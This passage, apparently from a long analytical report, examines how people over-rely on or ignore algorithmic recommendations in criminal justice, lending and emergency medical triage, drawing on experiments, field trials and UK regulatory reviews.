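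The result fits the theory about blame but does not prove it, because nobody measured what the judges feared. They may instead have complied because they thought the recommendation reflected what the legislature wanted. Either way, the recommendation changed their decisions without giving them a better forecast. A bank that replaces "12% risk of default" with "refuse" may also change its staff's decisions.

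### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People can also be too reluctant to follow software. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to abandon it, even when it is more accurate than they are, and named this tendency algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues later used the term algorithm appreciation for cases in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, because someone can start with a high opinion of an algorithm and lose it after seeing its first error.

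The kind of task may also affect how people respond to recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as spotting a fault or a disease, where the right answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on aversion has mostly used forecasts of what people will do, where even the best model is often wrong. If so, aversion would be a larger risk in lending than in reading scans. Users in these studies also gave up accuracy for some control over the algorithm's output, so some apparent distrust may be a dislike of lacking control.

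Experiments that change only the stated source of advice give mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites one in which wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Goulas and colleagues found that when a suggested mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from an algorithm (1.6 points away on average) than if they thought it came from a colleague (1.4 points). The researchers put the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics; the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

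The researchers suggest that harshness makes an algorithm seem competent, but their evidence is hard to interpret. They report in one place that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both versions, and in another that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability in the harsh version. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had already done.

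If the same asymmetry applied to loans, wrongful refusals would survive review more easily than wrongful approvals. That is speculative, and there is evidence against a general rule. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. (People had made those errors, not software.)

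### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

The strongest experimental evidence of professionals ignoring good advice comes from Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign". Each dermatologist answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and could then move the slider. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI was about 80% accurate, and had set it to be wrong in 5 of the 24 cases.

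The dermatologists rarely followed the AI's recommendations. Their relative AI reliance was 10% (139 of 1,384 cases), and their relative self-reliance was 86% (487 of 569). About 65% of their final answers were right, compared with the 79% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

The dermatologists kept a right answer in 86% of the cases where the advice was wrong and gave it up in 14%. When the advice was right, they corrected a wrong answer in only 10% of cases. By this count they were no better at accepting right advice than wrong advice, so the 86% probably reflects mostly a reluctance to change their answers. Küper and colleagues also measured how far the dermatologists moved the slider, and found that they moved it further towards correct advice than incorrect advice, but only by a tiny amount. Answers near the middle of the slider counted as wrong, so a dermatologist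 could take the advice seriously and still score as not having switched.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why these dermatologists resisted the AI's advice when the radiologists gave way. The dermatologists committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and they knew that the AI was wrong about one time in five. They also chose between two answers, which may be easier to stick to than a category on a longer scale. Because the experiments differ in all these respects at once, comparing them cannot show which one mattered. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI a little less, which is consistent with the imaging studies.

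Physicians can also fail to benefit from a language model's good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Median scores were 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for the model alone. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

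### Kentucky's judges drift back

People's response to recommendations can change as a tool becomes routine, which hour-long experiments cannot show. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) tracked the Kentucky law's effects across more than a million criminal cases. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), which interviewed Stevenson. By the start of 2016, more than half of that rise had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. Albright's data end in 2013, so the strong response she measured may have been partly temporary.

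This was not clearly under-reliance, because the recommendations were not clearly right. Stevenson found that missed court dates and crimes by defendants awaiting trial increased along with releases. A judge could accept the risk score as accurate and still think that the law tolerated too much risk. Overrides of this kind come from a disagreement about where to set the threshold, so a more accurate model would not remove them.

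Judges may also depart from recommendations for some defendants more than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a working paper by Albright in which Kentucky judges overrode low- and moderate-risk classifications more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities, so the overall consequences are disputed. An organisation that studies only its average override rate would miss such differences between groups.

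### Child-welfare screeners and the faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an accidental failure in a tool used by a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the calls it rated most dangerous. A technical fault fed the tool some wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a history. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

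The screeners had been taking the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls whose recalculated scores warranted its highest-risk label, up from 58% of equivalent calls before. Yet they noticed many of its mistakes. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those for which that score was too low and about 30% of the others. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they followed up in the first group and 15% of those in the second.

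Screeners were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly placed in the approval-required group, compared with 66% of that whole group. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding the tool, and many of the calls probably carried fairly high risk anyway, since most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones.

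De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the screeners' access to the original records and their experience of deciding without a score. Staff hired later, without that experience, might do worse. The fault was also unusually easy to work around, because the history missing from the score was still in the county's database. When a model produces a wrong score from correct data, the reviewer has no such discrepancy to notice. "Wrong" in this study means different from the score the model should have displayed, and that score may itself have been inaccurate for the child.

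### Which error to expect

The exact percentages from laboratory studies are not a reliable guide to daily work, because most of the experiments planted far more errors than a working system would produce, and no patient or student suffered when a participant got a case wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a randomised Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening in 105,934 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, while the reading workload fell by 44%. Radiologists can evidently do better with software that is usually right even if they are vulnerable to its wrong suggestions, so the trial's success does not show that they catch its mistakes.

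The direction of some laboratory effects seems more reliable than their size. Inexperienced reviewers probably defer more to recommendations, as several experiments on medical images suggest. Predictions about how workload or the direction of the error affects deference are much less certain. Laboratory studies also leave out conditions that could increase over-reliance, such as years of routine, rare errors and a manager who asks about every override.

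Over-reliance is most likely when checking a recommendation takes about as much work as deciding from scratch, and when agreeing is safer for the reviewer than disagreeing. A newly hired loan officer is in this position if she sees "refuse" before she opens the file, has four minutes to read it and must justify every override. Under-reliance is more likely in a senior colleague who has already made up his mind, remembers the software's last bad mistake and thinks the bank's threshold is too strict. Both may work in the same office with the same model, so telling all staff to trust it more, or to trust it less, would improve one officer's decisions and worsen the other's.

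## Credit decisions

So far the bank in the loan example has used one threshold. It lends to applicants with less than a 10% chance of default, and above that the officer's screen shows "refuse". A lender can also divide applicants into bands by risk. Suppose this bank approves those below 10% at its standard rate, refuses those above 15%, and refers everyone in between to an underwriter, an employee who judges whether a loan is worth its risk.

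An underwriter now reviews the application from the woman with the 12% score and might refuse her, ask for a payslip from her new job, offer her a smaller loan or charge her a higher rate. The bank expects to lose €180 on her at the standard rate. At the higher rate, which earns it €1,500 if she repays, it expects to gain €348 (0.88 × €1,500 − 0.12 × €8,100), assuming the larger repayments don't make her more likely to default.

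The managers who set the bands' limits and prices have discretion over every applicant, while underwriters have it only over those in the middle band. If managers lowered the upper limit from 15% to 13%, the bank would refuse more people in an afternoon than an underwriter does in months, and its records would not show any of those refusals as a human decision.

### Automatic decisions, overrides and bought scores

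Lenders use scores in three main ways, and the reviewer has a different amount of influence in each.

The first is full automation, which the software company ezbob sells to lenders. According to ezbob's *Governance Is Becoming a Capability*, a lender's own credit team sets the cut-offs, underwriters handle the exceptions, and more than 60% of applications in some deployments have gone through without manual handling. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but they show how few applications a person may ever review.

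In the second arrangement, an officer sees the recommendation and may override it. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a version of this for small-business and specialist lending, in which AI recommends decisions and underwriters guide the edge cases. How much the underwriter decides then depends on who defines an edge case. If the software refers only applications that score close to the approval cutoff, the underwriter won't see one whose score is far from the cutoff because of an incorrect debt record.

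In the third, the lender buys a score from a credit bureau and follows it. Suppose a furniture shop refuses credit to anyone whose bureau score is below 550. The clerk may formally be free to make an exception, but she doesn't know why an applicant scored 540, and the people who could explain it work for another company. The shop still chose the 550 cutoff and chose not to gather other evidence.

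Since one application can pass through all three, it is worth asking a lender what share of its refusals a person could have prevented.

### Lay people judging loans with a score

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested how much a model's risk score helps the person using it. They ran the test in 2019 with 732 members of the public recruited online. They first built a model from 206,913 loans made through Lending Club, using seven facts, including the applicant's income and credit score and the size of the loan. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model assigned the higher risk to the defaulter about 71% of the time, which is similar to other models of loan default.

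Each participant read short profiles of 40 borrowers and estimated the chance that each would default, in steps of 10%. About a quarter of the borrowers in the sample had in fact defaulted. Participants earned more for better estimates under a rule called the Brier score:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if the borrower repays. An estimate of 20% therefore scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults. The rule rewards people for stating their honest estimate of the risk.

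The researchers divided participants at random among six conditions. One group saw only the profile. A second also saw the model's estimate. The other four saw it with some addition:

- the model's estimate already filled in as the answer, which the participant could change
- a request for the participant's own estimate first, then the model's estimate and a chance to revise
- an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the risk
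- the true outcome of each loan, immediately after the participant's answer

Every version except the last reliably made people more accurate than they were with the profile alone. Asking people for their own estimate first worked best. Telling them the outcomes did not help. One outcome carries little information about a probability. If a borrower with a 12% risk defaults, that does not show the 12% was wrong, and a participant who raises her next estimate because of it will probably do worse.

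Participants were much poorer at judging the quality of the score. Green and Chen measured the model's influence on each answer as

influence = (final estimate − estimate without the model) / (model's estimate − estimate without the model)

If a participant would have put the risk at 20%, the model put it at 40%, and she settled on 30%, the model's influence is 0.5. If a person can tell when the model is reliable, its influence should be higher on the cases it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Participants did not adjust their reliance in this way in any condition, and they could not accurately assess their own performance or the model's. A score can therefore raise average accuracy even if the person using it cannot tell when to depart from it.

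The experiment tested for racial bias only in a parallel task about whether defendants would miss court or be re-arrested, and found it there. The loan data did not record applicants' race, age or gender, so the loan task could not show whether people apply a score differently to different groups of borrowers.

### Same risk, more refusals

A score could change how much risk people are willing to accept, as well as their estimates of that risk. For example, a loan officer who used to consider default only late in the file now sees "20% risk" at the top.

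Green and Chen (2020) ran a larger experiment to separate the two effects, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Its loan task asked 1,100 participants to imagine a government programme of home improvement loans for applicants who could not get affordable credit from banks. The programme's purpose is to lend to people on low incomes, but refusing risky applicants protects public money. The model's risk estimate came without a recommendation to approve or refuse.

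The researchers had three-quarters of the participants approve or refuse loans and the other quarter estimate the risk for the same pool of 300 applicants. Half of each group saw the score. The researchers used the average risk estimate for each applicant as a measure of what the deciders believed about that applicant. They needed these estimates because the score might have changed only people's estimates of the risk, and comparing approvals with and without the score would not have shown this. They used separate groups because asking the same person for an estimate and a decision would have drawn her attention to risk even if she had no score.

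People who saw the score were more likely to refuse a loan at every level of estimated risk. In simulations based on these results, this caution reduced lending by 8.3% compared with a scenario in which the score changed only people's risk estimates. In the parallel task about defendants, the score made people more sensitive to increases in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

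One weakness of the method is that averaging deciders' estimates hides how much they disagree. Without a score, their estimates for the same applicant probably vary widely, and seeing the score brings them closer together. Even if each person kept the same limit on the risk they would accept, refusals would then rise more steeply with the average estimate, because fewer people would misjudge an applicant who was clearly above or below that limit. This could explain part of the result about defendants, but it explains the loan result less convincingly, because refusals there also rose among low-risk applicants.

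Extra caution can benefit a bank. If its officers had been approving loans at a 14% risk when the break-even point was 10%, a score that made them more cautious would save money. But if officers become stricter because a percentage now appears on the screen, the lending policy has changed without anyone deciding to change it. A manager who wants a stricter policy can instead move the threshold, record the reason and measure the effect.

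### From volunteers to loan officers

None of these participants was a loan officer. In the second experiment, the people who approved or refused loans received a flat fee, so their decisions did not affect their pay. A loan officer works under a manager and a written policy, and sometimes remembers a borrower who recently defaulted.

Green and Chen argue that the results might still carry over to professionals. They cite studies in which financial professionals were susceptible to priming (the influence of a cue seen just before a decision) and to loss aversion, in some cases more than lay people, and in which more experience did not protect them against priming. These findings make the caution effect plausible among professionals but do not establish its size, since loan officers have usually been thinking about default for years before they see a score.

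Human underwriters' judgements also vary, so they are not a fixed standard for measuring the software. Sachan, Almaghrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration to Mitigate Decision Noise in Financial Underwriting*, worked with a specialist lending firm and compared its underwriters' past judgements with the outcomes that the data in each file would support. They treat the variation among those judgements as a problem to measure before a lender spends money on AI. Lenders often train models on past decisions. If one underwriter refused self-employed applicants whom her colleague would have approved, a model trained on both underwriters' decisions will learn a mixture of the two policies, and the firm may not have intended either one.

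The same thing can happen with overrides. If an officer wrongly refuses an applicant, a later model may learn from that refusal as an example of a "bad" borrower. This risk is greatest when the developer trains the model to predict the officer's decision. Training it to predict repayment avoids copying the decision directly, but the bank still has no repayment record for anyone it refused.

### Do officers' overrides add information?

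A lender can get part of the answer from its own loan records by checking how many borrowers defaulted after officers approved them against a "refuse" recommendation.

Suppose officers overrode "refuse" for 200 applicants whose average forecast risk of default was 12%. If the officers had picked them at random, about 24 would default. If only 12 do, the default rate is 6% and the bank earns €72,000 on these loans (188 × €900 − 12 × €8,100). In that case, the officers evidently saw something in the files that the model did not account for, perhaps a new job or a debt that the applicant had already paid.

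If 22 of the 200 default, the officers have done slightly better than the forecast, but two fewer defaults could easily be luck. The bank also loses €18,000, because an 11% default rate is still above its break-even rate of 10%. Officers can therefore know more than the model and still lose money by overriding it, if the loans they approve default at more than the break-even rate.

This comparison works only if the 12% forecast was accurate for these applicants. The model was trained on people the bank had lent to, and applicants the bank normally refuses may differ from them. If the model overstates the risk for everyone above the threshold, any officer who overrides it will look perceptive. Comparing the overrides with a random sample of loans from the same risk band would remove most of this problem.

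Overrides can add information and bias at the same time. Suppose the system recommends refusing a group of men and a group of women with the same forecast risk, and officers approve 20% of the men and 10% of the women. This difference alone doesn't prove bias, because the officers may have seen relevant evidence outside the model. But if 9% of the approved men then default and only 4% of the approved women do, the officers seem to have required women to be much safer borrowers than men before making an exception.

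Women granted exceptions could have a lower average default rate than men even if officers applied the same standard to both, if the women included many very safe applicants. A fair comparison would be between the riskiest man and the riskiest woman granted an exception, but the bank can observe only averages. A lender that finds this pattern should reread the files close to the officers' limit and separately review the cases in which officers refused someone the system would have approved. The bank also needs to know each applicant's group, which some loan records, like those from Lending Club, do not contain.

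### Whether applicants can spot the error themselves

An applicant knows things about her finances that no loan officer does, so a lender might hope that she will catch mistakes its own review misses. In *Credit where credit is due*, an experiment published by the FCA in February 2025, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine that they had applied for credit, and showed each of them five decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Because the participants stood in for applicants, the results are not evidence about how well loan officers catch errors.

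For each decision, participants saw the applicant's profile, which they were told to treat as correct, along with the outcome and an explanation. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for right answers. Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause:

- **Wrong data:** the algorithm had used a record of a debt collection account that the applicant never had.
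- **Too much weight on one fact:** it refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone.
- **A relevant fact ignored:** it left out an income of £280,000.

The researchers assigned each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average values for past applicants. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had used and showed how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

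| Share who rightly challenged the refusal | All available data | Facts used and their importance | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| A relevant fact ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

The shorter list of facts made people slightly better at noticing the wrong record, probably because they had fewer entries to check. Every explanation of the algorithm's reasoning made people worse at noticing the two errors in it. Adding the rule lowered the success rate by another 12 percentage points for one error and 5 for the other.

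Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it but stopped asking whether the rule was sensible. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results. All four groups accepted the correct decisions at about the same high rate, so general suspicion does not explain why people with the plain data list did better.

People's own opinions contradicted these results. Among those who saw only the data, 62% thought the information was sufficient and 72% felt confident about challenging a wrong decision. Both figures were higher in the other groups, by 12 to 16 percentage points for sufficiency and 4 to 6 for confidence. A lender that asked customers which explanation they found adequate would probably have chosen one of the less useful ones.

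Real applicants would find the task harder, because participants could see both the true profile and the algorithm's data, and knew that the algorithm could make errors. Refusing credit to someone with an income of £280,000 is also a fairly obvious mistake. Participants could challenge a decision with one click, whereas a real applicant might have to find documents and wait weeks. The researchers also defined "correct" by their own simplified predictions of missed payments, although a lender may have other reasons to refuse.

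The experiment had no group that received a vague reason or none at all, so it can't show how much any of these explanations improves on a standard refusal letter. The result for wrong data is still encouraging for the woman with the paid-off debt, because more than 90% of participants caught an error very like hers when they could see the record the algorithm had used.

### The bureau scores and the lender follows its policy

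Suppose her refusal letter gives "credit history" as the reason. She complains to the bureau, which says it only calculates scores and has never refused anyone a loan. The bank says it applied the same policy to her as to every other applicant. The officer says he cannot change a bureau record. All three may be right, but nobody has removed the debt from her file.

The bureau and the bank each describe their role as smaller than it was. The bureau controls which debts it lists, how quickly it removes them and how heavily its score weighs them. It also knows that lenders buy its scores to refuse people. The bank wrote the policy it says it is following, and chose the bureau and the threshold. It also decided whether an officer sees the entries behind a score and whether a disputed entry puts a refusal on hold.

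A simple check helps to locate the error. The bank can ask for a new score with the paid-off debt removed. If her risk falls from 12% to 7%, the wrong record caused the refusal, and the bureau should correct it. The bank should then explain why nobody checked an entry that decided the case. If the risk stays at 12%, correcting the record won't get her the loan, and her real dispute is with the weight the model gives to other facts or with the bank's threshold. A letter that mentions only "credit history" gives her no way to tell which of these situations she is in. (Whether a bureau's score can itself be the legally relevant decision was the issue in the Schufa case.)

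Mills states that firms regulated by the FCA remain responsible for outcomes even when their systems rely on outside models or infrastructure. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, named individuals must also take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in their areas. A lender that buys a score from a credit bureau therefore keeps its own duties, even if it refers an applicant's complaint to the bureau.

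The Mills review expects the Senior Managers Regime to become harder to apply as software takes on more of the work. It describes five levels, from a person using AI as a tool to a person only monitoring what AI does within set limits. The review thinks the regime works well for the first three levels, the third of which includes the underwriter who handles edge cases. At the two highest levels, it says the regulator may struggle to identify who was really responsible, or the responsible manager may lack meaningful control.

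For credit, the five levels may place the difficulty too far in the future. Mills distinguishes automation from autonomy and points out that adding AI to an already automatic loan assessment leaves the human role unchanged. That is true for the bank's staff, but an applicant automatically refused under a fixed rule ten years ago had no human reviewer either, and already struggled to find out who could change the result.

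The Mills Review draws on 140 written submissions, a consumer survey and meetings with firms. It does not measure how often reviewers catch errors, so it is more useful for deciding what to ask for than for judging how well current oversight works. The FCA's page on the review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), gives its publication date as 6 July 2026 and lists seven recommendations for the FCA's board to consider. One is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks. These recommendations are proposals, so they do not bind lenders.

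The review's most practical point for lenders is that a firm needs more than a person "in the loop". It should be able to state what that person is expected to do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how a case moves up to someone senior. A lender could, for example, show the loan officer the individual debts behind the score, let him suspend a refusal while the bureau checks one of them, and let him approve loans of up to €15,000 against the recommendation.

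Shared scores also make the usual advice, to try another bank, less useful. Mills warns that lenders using similar models could withdraw from the same groups of customers at the same time. A single wrong record can have a similar effect on one person. If five banks buy the same bureau's score, all five may refuse the woman because of one paid debt still recorded as unpaid, and the refusals will look like independent judgements. An officer who overrides the score gets her one loan, but correcting the bureau's record changes the score that all five banks see.

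## Medical triage

In triage, clinicians decide which patients to see first and what level of care each one needs. Emergency departments usually give this task to a nurse, who rates each arrival on a scale such as the Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is the most urgent and 5 the least. The nurse has about 3 to 5 minutes per patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Rating a patient's condition as less urgent than it is (under-triage) can delay the treatment of a serious illness. The opposite error, over-triage, uses staff and beds that other patients need, according to *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*.

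A nurse who moves one patient up the queue moves others down, whereas a bank can correct its refusal of one applicant without taking anything from the next.

Nurses' own ratings also vary. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* cites studies in which agreement between raters reached a kappa of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a nurse overrides the software, the disagreement may be no larger than one between two nurses.

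### Where software advises, and what its errors do to patients

| Point of advice | Commission error | Omission error |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency level in the emergency department | A nurse accepts "level 4" for a patient with a stroke, who then waits | The software gives no high-risk warning, and the nurse misses the signs of internal bleeding |
| Emergency call | A dispatcher sends a full cardiac-arrest team to someone who has fainted, and it is unavailable for the next call | No alert appears, the dispatcher does not recognise a cardiac arrest, and nobody starts chest compressions |
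| Alert for sepsis or deterioration on a ward | A doctor gives a large volume of fluid to a patient who has heart failure and no sepsis | No alert appears, and staff start antibiotics hours late |
| Order in which radiologists read scans | A radiologist follows the list, and a scan showing a bleed waits near the bottom | A radiologist reads an unmarked scan quickly and misses a tumour |
| Symptom checker | A patient with severe asthma stays at home on the program's advice | The program does not mention a warning sign, and the patient thinks nothing of it |

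In the last row the patient is the reviewer, and usually has no medical training.

### Urgency levels in the emergency department

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) analysed 170,723 visits to three American emergency departments before and after they introduced a triage tool. The tool uses a patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of admission to hospital. It converts these risks into a recommended triage level from 1 to 5. The nurse sees this level and a short explanation within seconds, and may assign a different level.

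After the change, nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes while the departments handled 9.6% more visits. Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 minutes of the 19-minute drop to the tool. Rating more people as less urgent can shorten stays because hospitals often send such patients to a fast track, where staff can treat them without a bed.

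The same shift could conceal under-triage. The analysis covers throughput and money, so it does not show how many patients in the lower levels turned out to be seriously ill, or how often nurses overrode the tool. *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a press article about the earlier clinical study of the tool, reports that nurses using the tool were more attentive to patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care. That finding is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in a period that included the pandemic, and some of the analysis's authors work for the vendor.

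*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports 76% to 92% agreement between AI recommendations and expert nurses in Canadian and Australian studies. These figures measure how well the software matches experts, not whether working nurses accept its advice.

The pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues gives more direct evidence on wrong advice, using written cases. Its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. Among the 34 participants without a time limit, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 on the seven-point scale at the first wrong recommendation, yet 16 accepted it. The averages don't show whether those who accepted it were the ones who doubted it. The share of correct recommendations rejected was 16%, or 13% if unrecorded answers are left out.

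The pilot is a poor guide to how often triage nurses over-rely on software. Participants judged a diagnosis and a plan, which nurses don't ordinarily do alone, and did not assign an urgency level. They had no patient to question and no queue, and the 45-second limit that half of them faced is not much like the pressure of assessing a person in pain while others wait. They also received feedback after each case, whereas a triage nurse may never find out whether the advice was right.

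### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

An emergency dispatcher has to recognise a cardiac arrest from what the caller says and then talk the caller through chest compressions. In Copenhagen, software transcribed the calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. It could display a prominent alert on the dispatcher's screen when the probability passed a set threshold. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software gave no explanation for its predictions.

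Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether dispatchers acted on these alerts. For 16 months, whenever the software suspected an arrest, they randomly chose whether the dispatcher would see the alert. After they excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

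Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The alert also did not make them noticeably faster. They recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared in the group that did not see it.

The alerts may still have been useful. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these cardiac arrests, so even following every alert could have added only 9.5 points. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7.

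The 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with the alert on the screen are more informative. At the other group's rate, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests without alerts, so the alerts may have prevented about 8 misses, or none. The 22 misses show under-reliance in real emergencies, because dispatchers had a correct warning and still did not recognize the arrest.

Blomberg and colleagues estimate that following every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests across the two groups and added 1,519 full emergency responses, about 28 for each extra arrest. The total number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%. A service with spare vehicles might well accept that increase, but it could be too much for one that regularly runs out of ambulances.

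The trial cannot show whether dispatchers over-relied on the software. The researchers excluded false alerts, so the results don't show how often dispatchers followed them. They also randomised only calls that triggered an alert, so the trial would not have detected whether dispatchers paid less attention when there was no alert. The software gave no alert in about 15% of cardiac arrests.

### Which patient gets the next ambulance

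Randomised trials of advice to dispatchers are rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review, found one among five studies of dispatch support. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial at two Swedish centres, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. When ambulances run short, dispatchers have to choose which of two or more waiting low-priority patients gets the next free one. In a random half of these situations, the software marked the patient it rated as being at highest risk.

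The researchers judged each choice by a standard early-warning score, calculated from vital signs that clinicians recorded later. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest or joint-highest score in 68.3% of 660 situations with the software's mark and 62.5% of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have done so 55.7% of the time.

The advice clearly influenced them. They chose the software's pick 80.9% of the time when they could see it and 54.0% when it was hidden. They also decided faster with the advice, in a median of 96 seconds instead of 202, which could mean either that it helped or that they discussed the patients less. A suspiciously large share of the repeat requests that the researchers had to discard had first been assigned to the group without advice, so some of them may have tried again in order to get it.

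Dispatchers would have done still better by always following the software, which picked the right patient in 72.2% of the situations. From these percentages it is possible to work out roughly what the overrides achieved:

- The software picked the wrong patient in about 183 of the 660 situations.
- Dispatchers overrode it about 126 times and finished with about 26 fewer right choices than the software alone.
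- They therefore spoiled 26 more right picks than they corrected wrong ones, so they can have corrected at most 50 of the 183.

At least 133 wrong picks, or 73%, went uncorrected. The trial contains both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the software may not have caused all 133 errors. Dispatchers working alone often choose the same patient. The early-warning score may also miss reasons for sending an ambulance that a dispatcher rightly considers, such as severe pain.

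The display showed whether the software's confidence in its recommendation was high or low. The software was right 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it at almost the same rate in both cases. They could have improved their results by overriding it only when its confidence was low.

The overall benefit is uncertain. The result only just reached statistical significance, and Spangler and colleagues warn that using a different random seed to fill in missing data could change whether it is significant. They also stopped the study before reaching the planned sample size because it had to go into a doctoral thesis.

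Several differences could explain why the Swedish dispatchers followed advice so much more readily than those in Copenhagen seem to have. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice by pressing a button. Following it required no extra resources, since the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. Their software was also usually right, while most of the Copenhagen alerts were false.

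### Precision, workload and alert fatigue

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, can be low even for accurate software if the event is rare. In Copenhagen, the software raised a false alert in only 2.6% of calls without a cardiac arrest. But out of every 10,000 calls, about 66 concerned an arrest. The software detected 56 of those and raised about 258 false alerts among the other 9,934 calls, so its precision was 56 / (56 + 258), or about 18%.

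Alert fatigue occurs when people ignore alarms after too many false ones. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) warn that software that monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can cause it.

Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients a day, of whom 20 are developing sepsis. Checking an alert takes a nurse five minutes, and the nurses together have time for 50 checks.

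| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | 38 |
| Precision | 14% | 24% |
| Time needed to check every alert | 9.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases found in 50 checks | about 7 | 12 |

With enough nurses to check every alert, the low threshold is better, because the software detects 16 of the 20 patients instead of 12. But if nurses can check only 50 of its 114 alerts and cannot tell which are real, they will find about 7 of the 16. The high threshold produces only 50 alerts, so they can check them all and find all 12 patients. A manager who chooses the threshold without counting the available nurses may therefore cause under-reliance that looks like carelessness by the nurses.

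The example assumes that nurses check every alert with equal care. If they became fatigued, they would also start dismissing alerts they had time to check, and the low threshold would perform even worse.

The Copenhagen trial displayed 2,581 alerts in 487 days, or about five a day for the whole dispatch centre. Any one dispatcher saw them only occasionally, so the number of alerts probably doesn't explain what happened. Dispatchers' distrust of the alerts is a more plausible explanation, given that more than four in five were false, but Blomberg and colleagues did not measure it.

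Hospitals can also change who receives the alerts. Nguyen and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, a system in which a rapid-response nurse reviews the software's output and decides which cases to escalate. Patients received antibiotics sooner after hospitals adopted the system. The improvement came from the nurse and the software together, so it does not show that an alert alone would have had the same effect.

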